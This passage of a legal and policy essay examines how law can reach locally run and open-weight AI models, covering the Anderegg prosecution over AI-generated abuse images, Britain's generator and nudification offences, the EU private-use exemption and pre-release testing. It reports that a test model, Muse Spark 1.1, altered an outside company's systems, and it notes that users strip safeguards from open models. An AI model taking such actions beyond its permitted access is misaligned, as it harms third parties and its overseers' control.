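That law is the basis of the case against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer charged in Wisconsin. *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Law.co's reprint of the appeal court's opinion, sets out the government's allegations. In October 2023 Instagram's owner, Meta, reported that a user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images in a direct message. The user had told the minor that he made them by typing prompts into Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices under a warrant. They allege that he had installed the model on his laptop, added components that widened the range of sexual content it could produce, and generated hundreds of images.

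Nobody noticed while he was only running the model, and the investigation began because he used a company's service to send its output to someone else.

Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring such material to a minor under 16. They concede that the images do not show an actual child. In February 2025 the trial court dismissed the possession charge because of *Stanley* but kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 a three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, unanimously upheld the dismissal.

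The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's laptop had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Almost everyone who runs a local model has downloaded it, so the government's argument would have left very little protection for anything people generate at home. The judges also refused to limit *Stanley* to images of adults, because that ruling had depended on where Stanley kept the films, not on what they showed.

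The government then had to show that generated images were more like the photographs in *Osborne* than like Stanley's films. It gave essentially the same four reasons that the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. The judges had misgivings about applying a ruling from before modern image models, but only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions. They noted that the 2002 ruling had left room for evidence of a much stronger link between generated images and abuse, but the government had offered none. The judges also looked at the research themselves and found no clear answer. A later prosecution with better evidence could therefore end differently.

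Judge Lee, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a separate one, which Judge Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arose. He recalled that Justice Thomas had foreseen in 2002 that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that an image showed a real child, and had thought the government might then be able to ban a narrow category of lawful images. Lee also raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image models. If developers need such material for training, demand for generated images could increase demand for real ones, which was the concern in *Osborne*. This argument is better than the four old ones, but its strength depends on how a particular model was made. It is strong against someone who collects abuse images to fine-tune a model, but weak against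 someone who uses a general model whose developer included a few such images by accident.

Anderegg still faces the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. The August ruling may not be final. The ordinary deadline for asking the Supreme Court to review it was 23 November 2026, but a justice can extend that deadline by up to 60 days, and a timely request for rehearing would reset it.

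The production charge could matter more to users of local models than the possession charge, because someone who generates an image at home has to produce it before he can possess it. If courts uphold production charges for images that never leave the house, the right to keep such images will do little to protect the people who make them. The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide whether to uphold such charges, because only the possession charge was before it.

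### Britain's offence of possessing a generator

Under British law, making, possessing or sharing an AI-generated child abuse image is already a crime, even in private. This applies whether or not the image shows a real child. But Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the Home Office minister Lord Hanson telling the House of Lords that the models fine-tuned to produce these images were legal. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) closes that gap for England and Wales, and the next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

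A person commits the new offence by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers model weights. The prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone has produced an image. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and an offender sentenced to at least 12 months also goes on the sex offenders register.

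As with the blueprint offence in New South Wales, possession for personal use is no defence. A person has a defence if they can prove that they did not know or have cause to suspect what the item was, or that they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover the investigation of crime, the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Internet companies are not liable for files they merely transmit, or for files they store for users if they did not know what the files were and remove them promptly on finding out.

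There is no general defence for research, so a developer who tests whether a model will produce abuse images commits a crime if it does. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies could not tell when their safeguards failed. Section 111 lets the government create a defence for testers it has authorised, subject to conditions and fees. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence under it until the government makes regulations. This matters most for open-weight models, which developers need to test before release. An independent researcher working at home will probably find authorisation harder to get than a large company.

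Baroness Kidron, who had campaigned for the generator offence, complained that the government was offering to permit testing but not require it. In March 2026 she proposed making providers assess whether their services could produce abuse images. Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that the government opposed this during the debate because it would duplicate the Online Safety Act and might create legal uncertainty.

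Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 72 takes effect only when ministers set a date, and they had not done so by late August 2026. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026) reports that possession offences for several other kinds of pornographic image began on 6 November. The government is therefore bringing the Act into force in stages, and may have brought the generator offence into force since August.

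### When a model is "made or adapted"

A capable image model can often produce forbidden images once its user gets around the safeguards. If that ability alone were enough for an offence, section 72 would criminalise many people who use open-weight models for ordinary pictures.

The wording points strongly against that reading. Section 72 concerns the purpose for which someone has made or adapted the thing. Section 111, on testing, distinguishes whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material from whether people may use it to do so. Parliament evidently understood the difference between purpose and ability, and the offence refers only to purpose. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also says that the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers.

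Lord Clement-Jones objected in the March debate that the bill did not address general-purpose models that people can easily manipulate into producing the same results. Kidron said that her original proposal had been wider, and that the government had narrowed it to files "deliberately and exclusively" created for abuse images. But the word "exclusively" does not appear in the Act. A court would probably convict someone who fine-tuned a model to produce both legal pornography and abuse images, because he would still have adapted it to produce abuse images.

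Some models are easy to classify. The Home Office describes offenders who train ordinary models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child. Fine-tuners often publish such changes as a small separate file that works only with a general model. That file is then the illegal generator, and the general model remains legal for everyone else.

Removing a model's safeguards is harder to classify. Suppose two men use the same published program to strip the filters from the same image model, one to draw adult nudes and the other to make abuse images. Only the second has adapted his copy for a forbidden use, but the two files may be identical. A prosecutor would need evidence from outside the file, such as messages, saved prompts or images made with the model.

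Whether possessing a model is an offence depends on the model's history, not on the holder's intent. If the second man gives his copy to a friend, the friend possesses an illegal generator and has to prove that he had no reason to suspect it was one. But a third man who downloads the ordinary, unaltered model to make abuse images does not possess an illegal generator. He commits a crime only when he adapts the model or makes an image, or perhaps when he comes close enough to doing so for the law of attempt to apply.

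Anderegg's alleged setup would be a difficult case in England. Components that widen a model's sexual range also serve people who make legal pornography, so his laptop would not clearly have held a generator until he used it. His prompts might count separately, because a saved list of them is electronic information that facilitates making the images. This uncertainty would matter little in his case, since prosecutors could charge him with making and possessing the images.

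Language models raise a similar problem. Since 2015 it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess an item that contains advice on abusing children sexually, and section 75 extends this to advice on creating abuse images. A language model without refusals might write such advice if asked. Saying that its weights "contain" a guide nobody has written would stretch the word, and a court would probably reject that reading. But a model fine-tuned on existing guides until it could recite them would be much closer to a copy of them.

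### Tools for undressing adults

The same Act deals with "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes the offence as making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply such a tool. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not cover possession.

| | Generators of child abuse images | Nudification tools |
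|---|---|---|
| Making or adapting | Offence | Offence |
| Supplying or offering to supply | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing | Offence | No offence |
| How a court decides what the tool is for | Whether someone made or adapted it for that use | Whether a reasonable person would think so in all the circumstances |
| Defence of having taken precautions | None | Taking all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
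| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | Not by late August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

A man who fine-tunes a model at home to generate fake nudes of his neighbour therefore breaks the law even if he never shares the model, but a man who only downloads and keeps the same model apparently does not. English courts might narrow this gap. In *R v Bowden* the Court of Appeal held that downloading an indecent photograph of a child counts as making one, because it creates a new copy. A prosecutor could try the same argument for a nudification model, but accepting it would come close to criminalising possession, which Parliament left out of the offence. Creating an intimate fake of an adult without consent is a separate crime, so the second man would break the law if he used the model to make one.

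There is good reason to treat the two tools differently. Nobody can lawfully make a child abuse image for private pleasure, but an adult can consent to an intimate image of herself, so a nudification tool has a few lawful uses. Parliament could therefore judge suppliers of nudification tools by the precautions they take, much as the EU does in its December 2026 ban.

The nudification offence may cover more general-purpose AI than the offence with the heavier sentence. A reasonable person might conclude that a company supplies an image model for undressing people if it knows that many customers use it this way, advertises the model's lack of limits and does nothing to stop them. An open-weight developer in that position would have to show that it took all reasonable steps before release. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police non-statutory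 guidance on the offence, but the courts will have to decide whether refusals that users can easily remove satisfy that requirement.

### Whether an American ban could survive

An American legislature that copied section 72 would have to deal with *Stanley*. A defendant would argue that a model kept at home is a private source of images, and that if he may keep the images, he may also keep the means of making them. The August ruling supports this argument because it extended *Stanley* to images from a downloaded model.

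The government could reply in two ways. It could compare the model with the guns and drugs in *Stanley*'s footnote, since a generator is a tool for making things, not something a person reads or watches. Or it could rely on *Osborne* where offenders had trained the model on real abuse. The Home Office reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models built on the likenesses of 128 named victims. Each of those models makes further use of a real child's abuse, and trade in them gives people a reason to collect more pictures. The second reply seems stronger. Oddly, it would mean that a state might be able to punish possession of such a model even where it could not punish possession of an obscene image that shows no real child. A ban on general-purpose models that are merely capable of producing such images would be much harder to defend.

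### What the offence adds when nobody is watching

Britain already punishes possession of the images, so the generator offence matters mainly when police find a model but no images. A person with a generator can delete each picture after looking at it and make more the next day, so he doesn't need to keep illegal images on his computer.

The offence doesn't help police find him, and they have only a few ways to do so. He may share something, as Anderegg allegedly did. Police may search his computer for another reason, as they searched Stanley's house. He may also appear in someone else's records. Some offenders sell their models, and if police seize a seller's customer list, they can now suspect each buyer of a crime just for buying a model. Before, they would have needed reason to think the buyer had made or kept images. This is probably the offence's largest practical benefit, but it doesn't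 apply to someone who builds a generator himself and tells nobody.

Since April 2026, the Act has also allowed border officers to make a traveller unlock a device, and to scan it, if they reasonably suspect that it holds child abuse images. The scan takes about 15 seconds and compares the files with a police database of known images. The Home Office acknowledges that the scan cannot detect images that are not in the database. It will therefore miss newly generated images, and the power does not cover scanning for models that generate such images.

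In trials before the Act, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and about 31 (70 percent) yielded useful intelligence. The officers presumably chose people they already suspected, so this rate is weak evidence about travellers in general. About a fifth of the people they asked refused. Refusing without reasonable cause is now an offence and lets officers seize the device for a full examination, which could find a generator or new images that the quick scan would miss.

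Officers could in principle look for known generators by comparing digital fingerprints, but an ordinary fingerprint identifies only an exact copy. Compressing a model or fine-tuning it slightly produces a different file that does the same thing, so a list of known files would catch only people who had downloaded a popular generator and left it unchanged.

Possession laws for other kinds of misuse would have to work differently, because few models are made only for fraud or hacking. An older offence in England depends on the holder's intention instead. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to possess any article for use in fraud, including a program or data. A man who keeps an ordinary language model on his laptop to write scam letters arguably commits that offence already, while a neighbour who has the same model but no such plan does not. This avoids the problem of latent ability, since nobody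 has to decide what the model is for. But the prosecution has to prove what the holder planned. It will usually find the proof in his prompts, messages or victims' complaints, and by then it can often charge him with the fraud as well.

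## What is lost when private use is exempt

Britain's generator offence and Australia's blueprint laws show that legislators can write rules for what people keep on their own computers. Someone who wanted the EU to do the same for AI use in general, by repealing the AI Act's exemption for private users, could argue as follows:

1. AI rules depend on a company that stands between the model and its user.
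2. Local use removes that company.
3. The personal use exemption frees the user from duties.
4. So when a person runs a model at home, nobody has a continuing duty to prevent its misuse.

The argument is roughly right, but each step leaves something out, and the omissions affect how much repeal could achieve.

### Testing the argument

Most of the AI rules that Sokhansanj reviewed depend on a company. China requires AI service providers to screen out illegal content and label synthetic material that could mislead people. It also forbids anyone, including private individuals, to remove the labels, but this achieves nothing if a local model never adds them. Developers can put conditions on use in their licences, but they usually enforce these by cutting off the customer, and they can't cut off somebody who already has the weights.

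Other rules, such as the AI Act's duty to test the most capable models, apply before a model has any users. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the Drupal software project, describes how an open release divides control among several parties. The developer decides whether to publish, a website distributes the files, a product builder connects the model to data and tools, and the user decides what to do with it. The essay proposes giving each party duties that match what it controls. On that view, a developer who published a dangerous model without testing it would be at fault, even though the developer could not have stopped the later misuse.

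A person who runs a model locally doesn't go through a company to use it, but still relies on other companies to reach a victim. A fraudster who writes letters on his laptop still needs an email account and a way to receive money. Anderegg came to police attention because he allegedly sent images through Instagram. These companies see only what the user sends, often too late to prevent harm, so they never see an image that its maker keeps. Someone who runs the model on a rented computer also still deals with the cloud company.

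The exemption frees private users from fewer duties than the argument suggests. Fraud, hacking and making child abuse images are crimes whoever commits them, and the AI Act's duties for deployers would do little to limit fraud or hacking even if they applied to private users. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that liability rules give companies a reason to be careful but do not deal with non-commercial misuse. A victim may still be able to sue a private wrongdoer under ordinary civil law, but she has to find him first, and he must have the money to pay damages.

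Some duties continue even when private use is exempt. The user must still obey the criminal law, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must still report serious incidents. But local use lacks a second person who has both a duty to prevent misuse and the ability to do so while the model is running. The developer can't see what is happening, and the user, who can, is the person misusing the model.

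A company that hosts a model monitors its users. If the EU repealed the personal use exemption, it would impose the duty on the person running the model, who is also the person the duty is meant to restrain. That could work fairly well for people who are careless or want to obey the law, but it would do little to stop someone who intends harm.

### Five things a host does

Regulators rely on hosting companies for at least five functions, and repeal would restore them to very different degrees.

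| Function | Hosted use | Local use | What repeal would restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A responsible party | The company, as well as its customer | The user, if anyone can identify him | A duty that an authority can enforce against a known user |
| Records | Account details, payments and often prompts | Whatever the user chooses to keep | Records kept mainly by law-abiding people |
| Intervention before harm | Filters, refusals and suspended accounts | Refusals that the user can remove | Some deterrence |
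| Investigation | The company notices misuse and traces the account | Police work backwards from the harm | Power to question someone whose conduct is not a crime |
| Correction or recall | The company changes the model for everyone | The developer publishes a new version, which users can ignore | Orders to delete individual copies |

Repealing the exemption would make private users the responsible parties in place of the hosting company. There would be a very large number of them, and the authority would not know who most of them are. Repeal would still help when a victim knows who harmed her, because the authority could then act against that person.

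Legislators could require private users to log what they ask their models. Law-abiding users would then have an intimate record that a thief or a suspicious spouse might read, while anyone planning a crime would turn logging off. A duty to record one's own crimes would probably also conflict with the right against self-incrimination.

A service that hosts a model can refuse a request when it arrives, but a rule for people who run models at home can prevent harm in advance only if they obey it.

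Repealing the exemption would help investigators mainly where harmful conduct is not a crime, because police who suspect a crime such as fraud can already ask a court for a warrant. If a woman complains that a former partner has made an intimate deepfake of her, and her country punishes only publication, the exemption may leave an authority with no power to question him. Legislators could restore that power without giving private users any other duties, as some countries did under the 1995 data protection directive.

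Local use hinders correction most. An authority that wanted to remove a dangerous model from private computers would have to order each owner to delete it, then either trust that they had done so or search the machines.

### Separating the exemption from the release

To see how much of the loss the exemption causes, suppose a man who is exempt from the AI Act uses a hosted model to write scam letters. The company can still read his prompts, refuse them, close his account and give his details to the police. Repealing the exemption would give him another legal duty, which he would ignore as he already ignores the law against fraud. Now suppose he moves to a local model while the law stays the same. The company's records, filters and investigators no longer cover his use, and nobody can update his copy. If the EU then repealed the exemption, an authority could hold him responsible, but only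 if someone first identified him.

Most of the loss therefore comes from releasing the weights, which made local use possible. The exemption accounts for part of the loss of a responsible party and a smaller part of the loss of investigation.

The two losses also interact. An exemption for users gives up little protection against misuse while a host has duties of its own. When a model runs locally without a host, the user is the only person on whom a legislature could place a duty during use, so the same exemption gives up more. Legislators could have been right to exempt private users when capable models were available only through companies, and still have reason to reconsider the exemption now.

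### How much harm repeal might prevent

A simple model helps to compare different kinds of misuse:

harm prevented per year = number of misusers × harm each one causes × share that the rule would deter or catch in time

The share should include only people whom existing law would not have stopped. Otherwise the model's estimate of the new rule's effect includes misuse that laws against fraud and murder already prevent.

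All the figures in this table are invented. The common harms could be private fakes and petty scams, and the rare harm could be an attack that kills many people.

| | Common small harms | One rare large harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers per year | 20,000 | 0.01 (one a century) |
| Harm from each | €2,000 | €20 billion |
| Total harm per year | €40 million | €200 million |
| Share deterred or caught in time | 5% | 0.1% |
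| Harm prevented per year | €2 million | €200,000 |

Each share is the product of three further guesses. For the common harms, suppose that 20 percent of cases are discovered before most of the damage is done, that the authority can prove half of those, and that half of the proven cases are ones no other law would have dealt with. That gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percent. For the large harm, suppose that 10 percent of plots are discovered in time and that the authority can prove half of them. Police who learn of a planned mass killing can already make an arrest, so suppose the AI rule makes a difference in only 2 percent of the proven cases. That gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.1 percent.

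Total harm is five times greater in the rare case, but repealing the exemption prevents only a tenth as much harm, because the share of harm it prevents is 50 times smaller. Total harm depends on the number of misusers and the harm each one causes. The share that repeal prevents depends heavily on whether other laws already cover the conduct.

Deterrence follows the same pattern, although it does not figure in the three guesses. Many people who make private fakes where this is lawful would stop if it became illegal, but an additional fine under the AI Act is unlikely to deter someone already willing to risk prison for fraud.

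Repeal would also cost €6 million a year if two million law-abiding users each lost €3 worth of time on compliance. To break even, the rule would have to deter or catch 15 percent of the people who cause common harms, or 3 percent of those who cause the rare one. Both figures are well above the shares assumed here. A duty that required nothing of users until somebody complained would take up almost none of their time, so preventing €2 million of harm might well be worth it.

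The rare case is much less certain. If the attack happened once a decade instead of once a century, repeal would prevent ten times as much harm, and the rule would break even at 0.3 percent. In July 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, dri.es reported no public evidence that an open-weight model had made mass-casualty harm much easier, but predicted that one eventually would. Since no such attack is on record, nobody can measure how often one would happen or what share a rule would stop. Anyone who fears such an attack enough can justify almost any rule by assuming it would stop a small share of attacks, so they ought to explain how the rule would stop an attacker whom the criminal law would not.

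### Privacy and political freedom

Opponents of repeal object first to surveillance. Sokhansanj argues that authorities would have to monitor personal computers to distinguish a person analysing her own data from one making a harmful deepfake, which would be impractical and would violate individual rights. Supporters of repeal can reply that authorities could wait for complaints instead of monitoring anyone.

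That reply is good but incomplete. An authority that takes a complaint seriously may have to search a computer that holds most of a person's private life, and some complaints will be false or malicious. If the law also imposed duties, such as keeping logs, that millions of people broke without knowing it, police could find a breach on almost any computer they wanted to search. These harms would fall on innocent people even if nobody monitored them routinely. This is a strong objection to a general repeal, but a much weaker one to a duty limited to something that few innocent people do, such as making realistic sexual images of someone without her consent.

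*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), by Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes a political case for local use. A dissident who plans a protest with a hosted model has to trust a company that can read her prompts. Governments can request the prompts, and spies or dishonest employees can steal them. Hosted services also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. A local model has none of these problems, although Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the AI assistants that activists need.

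This is a strong argument for publishing weights, but it supports the exemption less directly. An exemption in EU law doesn't protect a dissident in Iran, whose own government can ban anything it chooses. She benefits because somebody published a model she can download. The exemption matters more to journalists and activists in countries where governments mostly obey their own laws. If private users there had to register or keep logs, the state would have a list of people who prefer not to be watched, and a later, less scrupulous government could use it.

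### Driving use out of sight

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models may reduce what authorities can see more than it reduces the risk. If people lose access and have no supervised alternative, some will turn to informal channels or foreign providers with less oversight. In a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Gomes also cites a smuggling network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled AI chips in about seven months.

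Both examples show that people get around restrictions, but neither shows that the restrictions made things worse on balance. The survey counted organisations that suspected violations, which is weak evidence of how many employees broke the rules or how many more would have used the tools without a ban. Those employees were also using public services, whose operators could still monitor them. The smuggling case involved expensive hardware, and buyers still had to find a smuggler and risk dealing with one.

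The argument applies even less to repealing the exemption, since a person who runs a model at home is already out of sight. But repeal could push people who rent computers out of sight. If cloud companies began to question private customers, those who could afford a workstation might buy one and work at home. In the loss model, this would reduce the share that the rule catches. Gomes expects supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, to keep more people in view, though not those determined to avoid oversight.

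### Whether an imperfect rule is worth having

Opponents also say that a ban would affect only people who obey it, because anyone else could still find the weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, compares this with the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Many governments have banned guns anyway and, in his view, made the public much safer. They also ban child abuse images and copyright infringement, although offenders persist. Gomes, who is sceptical of restricting access, similarly argues that safeguards built into chips are worth having, just as door locks are, even though locks don't stop every burglar.

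A rule can be useful without stopping everyone. In the invented example, catching one misuser in 20 prevented €2 million of harm a year. But the comparison with guns or locks can't settle whether a particular rule is worth its cost, because it applies equally to a rule that catches one in 2,000. Copyright is also an awkward example for MacCarthy, because people copy files at home and decades of enforcement have not stopped them.

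MacCarthy wants the US government to ban models that fail a safety review and to enforce the ban through download sites such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which doesn't depend on watching people at home. He thinks this would make the banned models as unattractive to ordinary users as other things sold on the dark web. The main gap he sees is foreign hosts and companies that American law cannot easily reach. His proposal is a good answer to people who say nothing can be done about open-weight models, but it gives little support to repealing the exemption, because an authority can order a website to remove a file without placing any duty on the people who download it.

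dri.es would let a government block a model's release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, and that blocking it would reduce the danger and not just move access to another country or website. The essay intends this test only for blocking a release, but the second condition is a sensible one for repeal as well. A duty on private users that merely persuaded criminals to hide their models better would fail it.

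### When small private acts add up

A legislator might be reluctant to exempt private acts that each do little harm if a great many people commit them. American courts have dealt with this problem in cases about what Congress may regulate. In the Supreme Court case *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had a quota of 11.1 acres of wheat but sowed 23. The government charged him a penalty of $117.11 on the 239 extra bushels. Filburn objected that Congress could regulate commerce between the states, but not wheat that a farmer grew for use on his own farm.

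The Court ruled against him unanimously. It accepted that his effect on the market might be "trivial by itself", but held that the combined effect of many such farmers was not. A farmer who uses his own wheat doesn't buy any, which lowers demand and weakens a law meant to raise the price. Home use also varied from year to year by more than 20 percent of average production, enough to disturb the whole market.

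The Supreme Court's *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) applied the same reasoning to two California patients who used marijuana on medical advice, as state law allowed. Federal agents had destroyed six plants that one of them grew at home. The Court held 6–3 that Congress could ban marijuana even when it was grown at home for personal medical use. Officers would struggle to tell home-grown marijuana from other marijuana, and some of it would probably reach the illegal market, so Congress could reasonably believe that exempting it would leave a "gaping hole" in the drug laws.

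Part of this reasoning applies to local AI. Twenty thousand people who each make one intimate fake together do a great deal of harm, and an authority can't tell from outside who is misusing a model on a private computer. But every bushel of home-grown wheat affected the price in the same way, whereas most people who run local models harm nobody, so only those who misuse them add to the total harm.

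Adding up harms also increases only the first two terms of the loss model. The government could enforce the wheat quota because officials could measure Filburn's fields. They also refused him a marketing card, and without it his buyers risked having to pay the penalty, so enforcement relied partly on them. A private AI user has no field to measure and may have no buyers. The government won *Raich*, but little changed for the patients. According to Justia's commentary on the Supreme Court ruling, both women kept using marijuana, and the federal government said that enforcing the law against such patients was not a priority.

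Neither case decided whether a legislature ought to regulate small private acts. The wheat law exempted farms with no more than 15 acres of wheat, and the Supreme Court said in *Raich* that Congress might be justified in exempting patients because they differ from drug traffickers. A legislature can therefore accept that small acts add up and still exempt people whose combined effect is small or whom it could not realistically police.

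The Supreme Court may soon limit Congress's power to regulate personal use. A federal law dating from 1868 makes distilling spirits at home a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, although Congress lets people make beer and wine for personal use. Husch Blackwell's *Home Distilling in the United States* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about the ban in April 2026, eleven days apart. The losing side in one of the cases then asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Raich* or narrow it sharply. Barnett (2026), who represented the patients in *Raich*, supports that request in a brief that calls distilling for personal consumption purely local and non-economic. Dorf on Law's *Growing Wheat or Weed is Economic Activity, and so is Making Booze* (2026) takes the opposite view. On that view, running a local model to avoid paying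 for a subscription could also count as economic activity, since it removes a customer from the market, much as Filburn did.

On 19 October the Court agreed to decide whether the ban is constitutional (CBS News, *Supreme Court to decide legality of federal ban on distilling liquor*, 2026). It could do so without addressing *Raich*. Somin (2026) points out in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries* that the appeals court that struck down the ban considered only Congress's power to tax and its power to pass laws necessary for using its other powers.

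Even a ruling that overturned *Raich* would limit only the federal government. Ohio (2026) filed a brief against the federal ban on home distilling, although Ohio itself makes it a crime to distil at home without the state's permission. If Congress lost the power to regulate what people do with models at home, the states could still do so, within the limits set by constitutional rights such as the one in *Stanley*.

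## Rules that act outside the home

Legislators who want to limit misuse of local models can start with companies instead of private users. Before a model reaches a user's computer, a developer has published it, a website has distributed it, and a chipmaker or cloud company has supplied the machine. A user who then tries to harm a stranger usually has to get past another company, such as the maker of the software under attack. Rules for these companies can work without anyone inspecting the user's computer, whether or not private use stays exempt.

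| Where a rule could act | Who would have to obey it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the weights | Developers | EU testing duties are law for models with systemic risk; the US review is voluntary; US powers to block a model are proposals |
| Download sites | Companies that distribute weights | EU duties on illegal files are law; US limits on Chinese models are under discussion |
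| Rented computing | Cloud companies | US identity checks on foreign customers are a 2024 proposal |
| Exports | Developers and chip sellers | US chip controls are law; China's new AI controls are a draft |
| Hardware | Chipmakers | Location checks are a US proposal; limits on what a chip may run are only a suggestion |
| The point of harm | DNA suppliers, software makers, banks | Some duties are law, others voluntary |

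### Before the weights are out

A release rule requires a developer to test a model before publishing its weights, and to delay or withhold them if the results are bad enough. No other rule can affect every later copy of the model, including altered ones. It can address any misuse that testers can measure, which in practice means hacking and biology more than fraud. The rule places no duties on lawful users, but withholding a model keeps it from them as well as from criminals, including, for example, a hospital that wants a strong private model.

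The AI Act requires providers to test models with systemic risk, though they don't have to wait for approval before release. The European Commission has had the power to enforce this requirement since August 2026 and may require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall ends use of a hosted model, but if the weights have been published, it ends only the official downloads.

American policy has mostly favoured open release. Fortune (2024) reported that the NTIA saw no need to restrict open models for the time being. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* describes a section on encouraging open models in the Trump administration's July 2025 plan. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

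The White House showed AI companies the details of its AI framework in early August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework subjects closed models to review and expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. About a week later, WIRED reported that officials expected to add open models to the review once these reached the frontier. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) notes that this would reverse, or at least soften, what officials had just told the companies. A Chinese summary of the WIRED story, 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), puts the frontier at the level of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some officials feared that businesses would distrust open models without the same official approval, and also that a 30-day test would slow development.

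Outsiders can't check whether the change has happened. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework's text was still secret in September, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. On the public evidence, the review does not yet cover open-weight models. The secrecy also disadvantages small developers. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the White House left most open-source developers out of the preview, so they may one day have to meet rules that only their largest competitors have read.

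Even a wider review would miss most of the strongest open-weight models, because they are Chinese and the scheme relies on developers wanting the US government's goodwill.

MacCarthy attributes the exclusion of open models partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, and he wants Congress to require testing for both open and closed models. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy argues that this should not exempt it from testing. He is right, and the argument is stronger than he makes it, because Meta could correct a hosted model after release but not one whose weights it had published.

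Opponents reply that testing is pointless if users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove them from closed models by fine-tuning. This only partly answers the objection, because a company can stop offering fine-tuning to a customer who abuses it. A better answer is to test the model with its refusals already removed, so that the result also applies to the altered copies.

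A voluntary review can't stop a developer who disagrees with the result. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A shutdown order suits a hosted model, but published weights can't be shut down, so the power to block their release matters far more. In October a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for victims to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). All three measures are proposals. If American courts treat publishing weights as speech, any blocking power would also need clear standards,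 quick decisions and judicial review.

Other proposals would help open-weight developers rather than restrain them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls for a legal "safe harbor" in its subtitle. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. That could help businesses that choose a Chinese model only because it is cheap and good. It would do little about deliberate misuse, since a person planning a crime will pick the least restrictive model.

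### Releasing in stages

A developer can also offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. While the model is hosted, the developer can watch how people misuse it, and defenders can use it to find flaws. The only drawback for lawful users is that they have to wait longer for the weights.

A staged release works only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes between February and November 2019. In August, two computer science graduates published their own replica of the largest size, three months before OpenAI released the original.

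Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 was much shorter. KIberblick dates the model's presentation to 14 August 2026, two weeks before the weights appeared. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. According to the same news item, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training came with the downloaded weights, and users could undo it.

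Z.ai's two-week delay added little protection to the model itself, but it gave defenders more time. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, so another 14 days lengthens that lead by roughly 12 percent. The extra time helps if defenders use it to fix software, and a legislature could make it more useful by requiring developers to give security teams access during the delay. Neither EU nor US federal law requires this, and Z.ai chose both the delay and its length.

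### Download sites and rented computers

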